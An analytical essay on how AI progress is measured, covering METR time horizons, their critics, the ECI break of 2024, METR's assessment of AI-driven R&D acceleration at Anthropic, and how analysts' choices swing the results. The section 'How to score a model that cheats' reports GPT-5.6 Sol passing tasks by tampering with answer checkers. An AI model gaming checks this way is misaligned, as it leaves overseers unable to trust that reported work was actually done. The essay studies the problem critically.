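The human timings come from a small group. Witkin reports in *Against the METR graph* that HCAST recruited 140 people, mainly through the professional network of METR's employees. Most had more than three years' experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. The original study used 286 of their successful attempts on 97 tasks, or about three per task. Witkin objects that three people from one social network cannot represent software engineers in general, let alone humanity.

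He also criticises how testers were paid. They earned $50–100 an hour, so they made more by working slowly. But they could also earn bonuses. The bonus for succeeding was half the hourly rate times the average time testers spent on the task, and the bonus for being the fastest was the full rate times that average.

Suppose the rate is $80 and the average time is four hours. (The tester's own effect on the average is ignored here.)

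| Tester | Wages | Bonuses | Total | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 4 hours | $320 | $160 | $480 | $120 |
| Succeeds in 6 hours | $480 | $160 | $640 | $107 |
| Succeeds first, in 3 hours | $240 | $480 | $720 | $240 |

Working slowly is worthwhile only for someone who has no real chance of winning the top bonus for speed and nothing better to do with the extra two hours. The incentive Witkin describes is therefore real, but weaker than it would be under hourly pay alone.

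Slow testers would not necessarily change the conclusions. If everyone took 50% longer than necessary, every task and every horizon would look 50% longer, but the ratio between two models' horizons would stay the same. The bias distorts the trend only if it is larger for long tasks than for short ones. It could be, since people have more opportunity to work slowly during a day's work than on a 10-second question, and Witkin's criticism is strongest for long tasks.

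Other choices would make the measured task lengths shorter or longer. The METR author concedes that the best engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster than METR's testers, so timing them would give shorter lengths. METR left out failed attempts, reasoning that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Treating a failure after five hours as evidence that the task takes longer than five hours would give longer lengths. Using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would also increase them, by about 25%.

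Witkin also worries that models may have seen the answers. About a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, and he found a similar share among the task families he could trace to the original study. METR's comparison of private and public tasks only partly addresses this. Leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10% for most models, which suggests that the results are not mainly due to memorised answers. But METR counts only 28 of its 157 HCAST tasks (under a fifth) as public, so some of the tasks it treats as private may also have solutions online.

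### Length as a stand-in for difficulty

Even perfect timings would measure difficulty only if harder tasks take people longer. *The latest AI scaling graph*, by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, argues that this premise makes the vertical axis of METR's graph arbitrary. The time needed to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade, so it is unclear where songwriting should go on the graph. Marcus and Davis suspect that one reasonable collection of tasks could put GPT-4's horizon at 30 seconds and another could put it at 20 minutes.

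The premise holds fairly well on METR's own tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time a task takes humans strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. The paper's explanation is that AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skills and knowledge each step requires. If so, long tasks are harder because they give a model more chances to go wrong.

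The time a task takes people does not always predict whether a model can complete it. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with models' success, even though price should reflect the hours involved. The METR author says he still does not know why. His colleague calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for what is difficult for a model.

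Marcus and Davis are right that the 4-minute figure depends on METR's tasks as well as on GPT-4, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 can do whatever a person does in 4 minutes. But their example is less damaging to comparisons between models. METR tested GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 on largely the same tasks, and a collection that put GPT-4's horizon at 20 minutes would probably give Opus 4.6 a longer one too. The ratio between them could still change, because one model might gain more than the other.

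### Clean tasks, mostly in software

The original study lists five ways its tasks are easier than real work. A computer can score them, they involve no other people or AI agents, they seldom limit resources such as money or computing power, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the environment changes only when the model changes it. The tasks are also self-contained, while an engineer at a company usually needs to know a large body of existing code.

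METR turned such differences into 16 "messiness" factors and scored every task that takes a person at least a minute on them. On the messier half of these tasks, no model from early 2025 succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the study's main result. The success rate alone does not show how much shorter the horizon for messy work would be, because the rate also depends on how long the tasks are. But it does show that the published horizons should not be read as forecasts for ordinary jobs.

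The gap may be difficult to close. Developers can train a model on any task that a computer can grade, by rewarding answers that pass. To avoid overestimating what models can do, METR would therefore have to build more realistic tasks than the laboratories use in training, which the METR author considers hard. Companies' records of real research work do show lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts its agents' success rate at 46% on tasks of two to four hours in October 2026. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* treats such figures as evidence against forecasts based on METR's graph.

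The measure can also understate capability. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by an author who works at METR, points out that agents had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), either of which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than a horizon of half a day would suggest. Both jobs have unusually precise specifications, so they are perhaps among the cleaner tasks.

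When METR applied the method to other fields, it found horizons similar to those for software in mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. The METR author estimates that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

A software horizon therefore measures capability in one field, not generality. Horizons for many fields could be quite useful for measuring generality, because they would all be in the same unit. A model with a horizon of 10 hours in software and 10 minutes in using a screen is uneven by a factor of 60. If both horizons double, the model has become more capable but no more even. Nobody has measured horizons in enough fields, or over enough years, to determine whether the best models have become more general.

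### The update of November 2026

METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on 20 November 2026, in response to the shortage of long tasks and to part of the criticism about clean ones. The report's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suites, and others that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities continue to grow exponentially. It gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot. The METR author gave six to seven months for the long-run trend in the original study, so the four-month figure probably describes only the more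 recent models.

Models did worse where the work called for judgement. In one test they had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. METR (2026) had already included a collection of rated arguments and a contest in training a small language model on a limited budget when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, before the model's release.

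Models improved somewhat on the design task. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the verdict that none of the evaluations was useful, unless work can clear METR's bar without being useful. Two verbal grades a year apart suggest improvement but don't show how fast it was. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

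A horizon is also harder to define for these tasks. Someone has to decide what counts as a successful research idea, and competent judges may disagree, whereas a program either passes its tests or fails them. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the weaker results. The difference between the two kinds of task matters for claims about general capability, because average performance on checkable tasks can rise quickly while performance on other tasks hardly changes.

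### Hours or doublings

Even if the horizons are exactly right, ability may not be growing exponentially, because the time humans take to complete a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty.

A system's time horizon can grow exponentially even if its ability rises at a steady rate. For example, each extra digit on a combination lock with only zeros and ones doubles the number of combinations. A person who tries one combination per second needs about 17 minutes to try them all for 10 digits, 34 minutes for 11 and 68 minutes for 12. If each year's new machine can handle one more digit than the last, the horizon doubles every year while ability, counted in digits, rises by one.

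In general, if each unit of difficulty d multiplies human time by a constant k, then

t = t₀ · kᵈ

and a model of ability a, meaning one that succeeds half the time at difficulty a, has the horizon h = t₀ · kᵃ. Steady growth in a then produces exponential growth in h. METR's own formula fits this reading, since it uses the logarithm of time. Going from 1 hour to 2 hours reduces a model's log-odds of success by as much as going from 10 hours to 20. The ECI points the same way, because at its launch a constant gain of about 5 points went with each doubling of the horizon.

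But not all work is like a lock. Copying a list ten times as long takes ten times the effort but is hardly more difficult, and the same is largely true of counting words in a long passage. If long tasks are mostly sequences of short ones, time is closer to proportional to what the model has to achieve. METR's suite probably contains both kinds of task. Lewis's objection to the ECI's intervals in *General capability* (2026) therefore applies here too. A good fit to the logarithm of time does not prove that equal ratios of time are equal steps in ability.

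The alternative is to treat time itself as the quantity of interest. Employers pay for hours, and hours can be added together, unlike units of ability. On this view, the practical change is from replacing minutes of labour to replacing days of it, and whether the model's underlying ability grew steadily or exponentially does not matter.

There is also a mechanical argument for measuring tasks by time. If a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work, its success rate on a task that takes a human time t would be (1/2)^(t/h), where h is its 50% horizon, and doubling the horizon would mean roughly halving the rate of mistakes. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 3 hours 51 minutes for Opus 4.6, but the fitted value is about 1 hour 10 minutes. The flattened curve may explain part of the difference, but the simple rule does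 not describe the results well. More likely, models find some short tasks hard and some long ones easy.

Measuring the horizon in hours also gives it an economic meaning that is only partly justified. For example, a job might consist of five tasks lasting 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, and a model might complete every task no longer than its horizon.

| Horizon | Tasks completed | Share of tasks | Share of hours |
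|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2 of 5 | 40% | 10% |
| 4 hours | 3 of 5 | 60% | 23% |
| 8 hours | 4 of 5 | 80% | 48% |
| 16 hours | 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% |

Each doubling of the horizon adds one task but roughly doubles the hours covered, so the same progress is steady when counted in tasks and exponential when counted in hours. A job with a different mix of tasks would give different numbers. Real models also fail on some tasks below their horizon, and people have to find and fix those failures. The METR author warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because a model that needs half as many interventions may need more work at each one.

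He also sees a good argument that the logarithmic scale must eventually break down. An AI system able to do any intellectual work that people can do could presumably complete tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. The horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point to get from 12 hours to infinity, even if ability rose steadily. The data provide little evidence about when or how sharply this would happen. In a well-known forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, changing only the assumption about this growth moves the predicted arrival of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

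## Testing whether progress has sped up

To establish that AI progress has sped up, an analyst has to show that the trend steepened by more than chance would explain, and that the change came from the AI models, not the tests.

### One line or two

The usual method starts by fitting one straight line to the scores over time. The analyst then fits a line that may bend once:

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

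Here t is a model's release date and τ is the date of the bend. The score rises by b per year before the bend and by b + c per year after it. If nobody knows τ in advance, the analyst tries every plausible date and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

The bent line can never fit worse than the straight one, because setting c to zero makes them identical. To see whether it fits better by more than luck, the analyst compares the summed squared errors of the straight line, E₁, with those of the bent line, E₂, for n models:

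F = (E₁ − E₂) / (E₂ / (n − 3))

A larger F is stronger evidence for a break. The comparison is necessary because a straight line can fit very well even when the pace has changed. For example, the yearly scores 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 rise by one point a year and then by two, yet a single line accounts for 97% of the variation in them. Ho and colleagues described the scores behind the ECI as rising linearly, and Epoch AI later found a break in the index.

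Searching for the break date makes a false alarm more likely. If an analyst tests ten dates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true chance is lower, though still well above 5%. One remedy is to simulate thousands of series that follow a single straight line with as much noise as the real data. The analyst then searches each series for its best break and counts how often F is at least as large as it was for the real scores.

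### The break of 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change in how fast the best ECI scores rose, using scores up to December 2025, and dated it to April 2024. The best score rose by about 15 points a year after that date, 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay about progress in 2026, notes that the date is ironic because people were saying at the time that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, was hitting a wall.

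The date of the speed-up is uncertain. Epoch AI later estimated, using data up to September 2026, that the faster trend began in September 2024 and runs at 14 points a year. OpenAI released the first version of o1, an early reasoning model, that same month. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them by rewarding correct answers.

Some of the speed-up may come from a single jump at o1. The record rose by 12.7 points in the six months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and then by 19.8 points in the 18 months to Claude Fable 5, or about 13 points a year. That is still well above 8 points a year, so the jump would explain only part of the speed-up.

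Epoch AI cross-checked its result on a mathematics subset of the index, METR's time horizons and WeirdML, and found no break on WeirdML. This deserves some weight, because a near-doubling of the pace should be noticeable there. For a model that scores about 50% on WeirdML, a gain of 8 ECI points adds about 16 percentage points to its score, and a gain of 15 adds about 30. But WeirdML is one benchmark, and progress on it could differ from progress elsewhere.

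### How two measures could share one error

METR's time horizons also grew faster from 2024, but this is not fully independent confirmation, because they are closely related to the capability scores. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models that had both scores to predict the logarithm of the time horizon from the capability score, and checked the prediction on the rest. The fit was strong, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. Two measures that track each other this closely will usually speed up together, whether the cause is better models or a flaw that affects both.

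One possible flaw is that new tests arrived at the same time as the new kind of model. Benchmark designers want tests that distinguish between the leading models, and after 2024 that meant difficult reasoning problems. If scores on those problems rise more sharply with ability than scores on older tests did, steady progress can look like acceleration.

Suppose ability grows by one unit a year. An old test has discrimination 1 and difficulty 1, and a new test has discrimination 1.5 and difficulty 3. The model from year 2 takes both tests, and its scores are used to link them. An analyst who assumes that the two tests have the same discrimination converts the scores as follows.

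| Year | True ability | Score on old test | Score on new test | Estimated ability | Estimated yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 27% | | 0 | |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 73% | 18% | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | | 50% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | | 82% | 5 | 1.5 |

The analyst reports a 50% speed-up that never happened. A break test would confirm it, because the estimates do bend in year 2.

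The ECI avoids this mistake by estimating each benchmark's discrimination separately. If the year-1 model also takes the new test, it should score about 5%. The year-1 and year-2 models are then 1 unit apart in log-odds on the old test and 1.5 apart on the new one, so the new test's discrimination is 1.5 times as high.

This correction is fragile when the older model scores close to zero. On a new test with 100 questions, the year-1 model should get about 5 right and the year-2 model about 18, which gives a discrimination of about 1.4. If the older model gets three more right by luck, the estimate falls to 0.9 and the correction disappears. Few old models have scores on new tests, and many of those scores are near zero.

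The correction also depends on the ECI's assumption that all benchmarks share a common curve, and it assumes that they all measure the same ability. If training on reasoning problems mainly improves reasoning, and reasoning tests make up a growing share of the index, the index will count a gain in reasoning as a gain in general capability.

METR's horizons lack even this correction, because METR fits a slope for each model but not for each set of tasks. If success on long tasks rises more sharply with ability than success on short ones, growth in horizons will speed up once models become good enough for the long tasks to matter. Both series could contain an artefact of this kind, but the objection doesn't establish that either does, and the size of any effect is unknown.

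### METR's investigation at Anthropic

A second claim of acceleration concerns only Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR examines whether the company's models have been improving faster and how much of the change is due to the company's own use of AI.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

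The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has been about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most of the people who worked on the project hold this view, though some disagreed.

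The result depends on which models are included. Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model had reported a speed-up of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and says their training runs ended between July and October 2026. Outsiders cannot test these models. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices in the analysis gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4.

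Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and show other developers how to go faster.

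This makes the finding hard for outsiders to assess. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* cites the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who points out that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic left unredacted. Finding another explanation for the scores therefore does not refute METR. But readers cannot give much independent weight to evidence they have not seen, and METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

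The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the speedup. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not part of the project, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, and that it applies only if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic reported publicly in August that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to 80,000 Hours, METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the scores alone cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it.

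### A steeper slope or one large jump

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. 80,000 Hours reports that allowing for this gain leaves a speed-up of only about a factor of 1.4.

The AECI trend rises by about 29 points a year after October 2025, so the earlier rate was about 15. If the underlying rate is now 1.4 times the old one, it is about 21 points a year, and a jump would have to account for roughly the other 8 points of the past year's gain. If the rate had not changed, the jump would have to account for about 14.

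dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways, for example with only public models or only models from the Opus family. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the pre-Mythos one matched the data quite well. In dprkay's view METR's assessment rules out a jump alone, but not a jump combined with a more moderate acceleration.

People had noticed the jump months earlier. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on Mythos Preview, estimated that Anthropic had made about six months' normal progress in two months, and asked whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. The jump was less obvious on the public ECI. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that outside estimates placed Mythos on the trend that began in 2024. A model can therefore be above its developer's trend while still being on the trend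 for the whole field.

### Catching up from behind

That difference is central to the explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist started in 2024. When the ECI scores are separated by company, the 2024 speed-up comes from OpenAI's models. They began improving about twice as fast and took over the top of the ranking, so for a time OpenAI's trend and the trend in the record were nearly the same. Anthropic's models show no speed-up in 2024, but they too began improving about twice as fast in late 2025, and this is visible on the ordinary ECI without any internal models.

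On this reading, each company's progress sped up once, probably because of large-scale training on reasoning problems, which Anthropic adopted later. nostalgebraist also says that nobody credited the 2024 speedup to AI coding help, because AI systems were not yet good enough at it. If the earlier speedup happened without such help, the later one may have too.

The estimate of 1.4 for all developers' models fits this account, since a company that is catching up will speed up more than the field does. METR says Anthropic's earlier figures may understate its progress. Alternatively, it suggests, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make its progress look too small in comparison with theirs. 80,000 Hours reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the issue with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it.

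A slow baseline would produce the same pattern, because the speed-up is the later rate divided by the earlier one. With a current rate of 29 points a year, an earlier rate of 15 gives a speed-up of 1.9, but an earlier rate of 20 gives only 1.45. METR lists an unusually low growth rate between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. If the baseline was slow, Anthropic's models would still have improved quickly over the past year, but calling that pace double the normal one would be misleading.

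### Spending, and the share credited to AI

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have proposed more spending as another possible cause. Steady growth in spending would not be enough by itself to speed up the trend. If the computing power used for training triples every year, it contributes the same amount to the trend each year, and it contributes more only if it starts growing faster. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

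Other things that money buys, such as researchers, data and computing power for experiments, could still explain the speed-up. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when it began. According to the summary by 80,000 Hours, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but cannot explain why it has lasted. METR's finding on compute is also compatible with Ord's jump, because a company can increase its computing power at a steady average rate and still use an unusually large share of it on one model.

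METR's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026 comes from Anthropic's use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this estimate. The public evidence is mainly interviews, informal staff polls (which METR treats as weak), and timing. The speed-up began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, but reasoning training could have caused both.

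Cotra works out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the rate of progress. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so their contributions add on a logarithmic scale. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. To double total progress from two units to four without faster growth in compute, algorithms would have to contribute three units, triple what they did before. If algorithms used to contribute two units out of three, they would now have to contribute five out of six, or 2.5 times as much.

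Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, so that progress depends on the square root of each, tripling algorithmic progress with the same experiments takes nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the range at four to nine times, and perhaps ten today, because each further improvement is harder to find. If labour matters more, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling takes about 4.8 times as much labour. Either way, AI must have made Anthropic's researchers several times as productive to account for most of a doubling, and anyone who doubts that has a reason to doubt the 80%.

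### Tests that would tell them apart

Evaluators could test the shared-artefact objection by running old models on new benchmarks. They could run GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same harness on every benchmark released since 2024, then compare the log-odds gap between the two models with their gap on older benchmarks. If the gap is typically 1.9 times as large on the newer benchmarks, sharper tests can explain all of Epoch AI's 90% speed-up, but if it is the same size on both, they explain none of it. Evaluators would need many benchmarks on which the older models score well above zero, and developers would have to keep those models available.

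A fixed set of tests covering the whole period would avoid the problem of linking. The tests would need a wide range of difficulty, as WeirdML has, so that neither the models of 2023 nor those of 2026 get the lowest or highest possible score. If the score trends on a dozen such tests in different subjects all bent upwards in 2024, WeirdML would look like an exception. If most of the trends stayed straight, the break in the index probably came from replacing the tests.

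Analysing each type of test separately would show which kinds of task any real speed-up covers. The AECI covers mainly tasks that are easy to check, which METR gives as another reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. Scores on tasks that need expert judges could have kept rising at the old rate. Test scores could also understate a speed-up. 80,000 Hours reports METR's observation that mathematics scores have not sped up much, even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

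We can only tell a steeper slope from a single jump by testing later models. If METR's trend continues, Anthropic's best AECI score should rise by about 29 points between October 2026 and October 2027. Ord's reading implies a rise of about 21 points, and a return to the old rate implies about 15, as long as there isn't another unusually large training run in that time. These predictions differ by 6 to 14 points, which should be visible because two of the unreleased models differ from public models of the same date by only 1.6 to 1.7 points.

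None of these results would show that AI caused the speed-up. To test that, Anthropic could randomly assign some research projects to teams that use only an older model and compare their progress with other teams' progress. The company would have to accept slower work on those projects, and the comparison would miss any benefit that spreads from one team to another.

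## How the choice of numbers can decide the answer, and how to prevent it

METR's best estimate is that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, but other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. A reader with a settled opinion about AI could quote whichever end of that range supports it without making a statistical error.

Anyone who analyses data has to make many decisions, such as which cases to leave out and which outcome to measure. In 2013 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued that these decisions can produce a false finding even if the researcher is honest and runs only one analysis. This can happen if the researcher would have chosen a different analysis had the data been different. Gelman and Loken called this problem the garden of forking paths.

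Suppose progress has been steady, and an analyst looks for a speed-up in METR's time horizons. If the 50% horizons happen to bend upwards, she tests those because they are the standard measure. If they look straight but the 80% horizons bend upwards, she tests the 80% horizons, reasoning that employers care about reliability. Either way, she reports one test and states a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the two series had independent errors, the actual chance of a false alarm would be 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%. METR's series share data, so the increase would be smaller, but an analyst of AI progress usually has far more than two options.

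### Three start dates, three speeds

In January 2026 METR published doubling times for its 50% horizons over three periods.

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Each figure correctly summarises its own period, and each start date can be defended. Starting in 2019 uses the most data, but the early figures are the least reliable. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the enlarged task suite, partly because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Starting in 2024 best describes the current generation of models. But an analyst who picks 2024 because the line seems to bend there is using the data to choose the break date, which makes it more likely that they will find a change in trend that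 isn't real.

A doubling time measured over a short period also depends heavily on the last model included. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 6 hours instead of 12, the doubling time since GPT-5 would rise from 91 to 182 days, but the doubling time since GPT-4 would rise only from 141 to 163 days.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August. Five months later, METR estimated 89 days for the whole period since 2024, shorter than both earlier estimates. By then METR had added models from late 2025 and enlarged the task suite, and the published doubling times don't show how much each change contributed.

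Another choice is how to convert the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. In the refitted results, difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

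Fithian's correction should make the recent speed-up look larger rather than explain it away. The best models crossed the easy stretch between March 2023 and December 2024, when their time horizons rose from 4 minutes to 40. Their horizons grew faster after that, on tasks where each doubling is harder.

### How to score a model that cheats

A model cheats on a test when it passes without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that checks the answer. In June 2026 METR reported that the 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol could be 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

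An evaluator can count attempts in which a model cheats as failures, count them as successes, or drop them, and the choice matters a lot. For example, a model might make 100 attempts at tasks of one length, succeeding honestly in 40, failing in 30 and cheating in 30. The last column assumes a success curve as flat as that of Opus 4.6.

| Cheating attempts | Success rate | Horizon, relative to the first row |
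|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40% | 1 |
| Dropped | 57% | 3.2 |
| Count as successes | 70% | 8.2 |

When the fitted curve is flat, a modest difference in success rate greatly changes the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The two higher figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are also extrapolations far beyond the data, since no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours.

The right rule depends on the question. Someone who wants to hand work to the model should count cheating as failure, because the work has not been done. Dropping the cheating attempts probably overstates the model's ability, since a model is more likely to cheat on tasks that it can't do honestly. Counting cheating as success comes closer to measuring the ability to get past a checker, which matters for security but is a poor guide to how much software engineering the model can do. For the ordinary meaning of the time horizon,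 11.3 hours is the most defensible of METR's three figures, though it may be too low if the model could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI agent into small game-like environments, where it has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People solve essentially all of them. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the score of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, depended on the harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark. It scored 99.9% in a second harness, called a provider adapter, and used fewer moves there than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels.

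Both runs used the same model. The standard harness discards the model's internal reasoning after every move, so that evaluators can compare models from different companies on equal terms. The adapter lets Astra keep that reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% score in its opening summary and calls the benchmark saturated.

The adapter is fairer for comparing Astra with human testers, because people keep their memories between moves, but the standard harness is fairer for comparing it with other models. Mixing the two in one series would be a serious mistake. If an analyst plotted earlier models' standard scores and then Astra's 99.9% with the adapter, 37 percentage points of the latest gain would come from the change of harness.

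### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google and other institutions listed "emergent" abilities of language models. On tasks that tested these abilities, smaller models scored no better than chance, but scores rose sharply once models passed a certain size. If abilities really appear this way, nobody can predict what the next model will do by looking at the current one.

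In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the sudden jumps in ability came from the scoring. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under one of two metrics. One gives credit only for an answer that matches exactly, and the other only for ranking the correct multiple-choice option first.

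Arithmetic shows the effect. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n digits right with probability pⁿ. Here are five successive models, each better than the last by the same amount.

| Chance of getting one digit right | All 5 digits right | All 10 digits right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
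| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |

On a test of 100 ten-digit sums, the first two models would probably score zero. The ability would then seem to appear suddenly, even though accuracy per digit rose by a steady 10 points. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by the number of symbols that would have to change to make each answer correct, and most of the sharp jumps became smooth curves. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough metric.

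Defenders of emergence answered that a metric with no partial credit is often the relevant one. A bank has no use for a sum with nine correct digits out of ten, so the model's usefulness jumps even if its accuracy per digit improves only gradually.

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues made a more direct objection in 2024. They compared models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rather than by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value and then improved, even under metrics that give partial credit, so the choice of metric doesn't explain every such pattern. A smooth metric doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. In a later paper, Schaeffer and other colleagues found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probability a model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one.

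The arithmetic example and the rescored answers strongly suggest that a jump in an all-or-nothing score is not by itself evidence of a jump in the underlying ability. It is still an open question whether some abilities appear abruptly.

### Two cases from the same record

METR's chart is easy to read selectively. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and investors who search the chart for signs that the boom is slowing, that it is speeding up, or that they were right all along. Here is what a believer in rapid progress and a sceptic could each take from published results.

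| Choice | Figure for the believer | Figure for the sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Start date of METR's trend | doubles every 89 days | doubles every 196 days |
| Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | over 270 hours | 11.3 hours |
| Harness for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Success rate required of Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours (at 50%) | 1 hour 10 minutes (at 80%) |
| Models used to measure the recent speed-up | 1.9 times (Anthropic, with unreleased models) | 1.4 times (all developers) |

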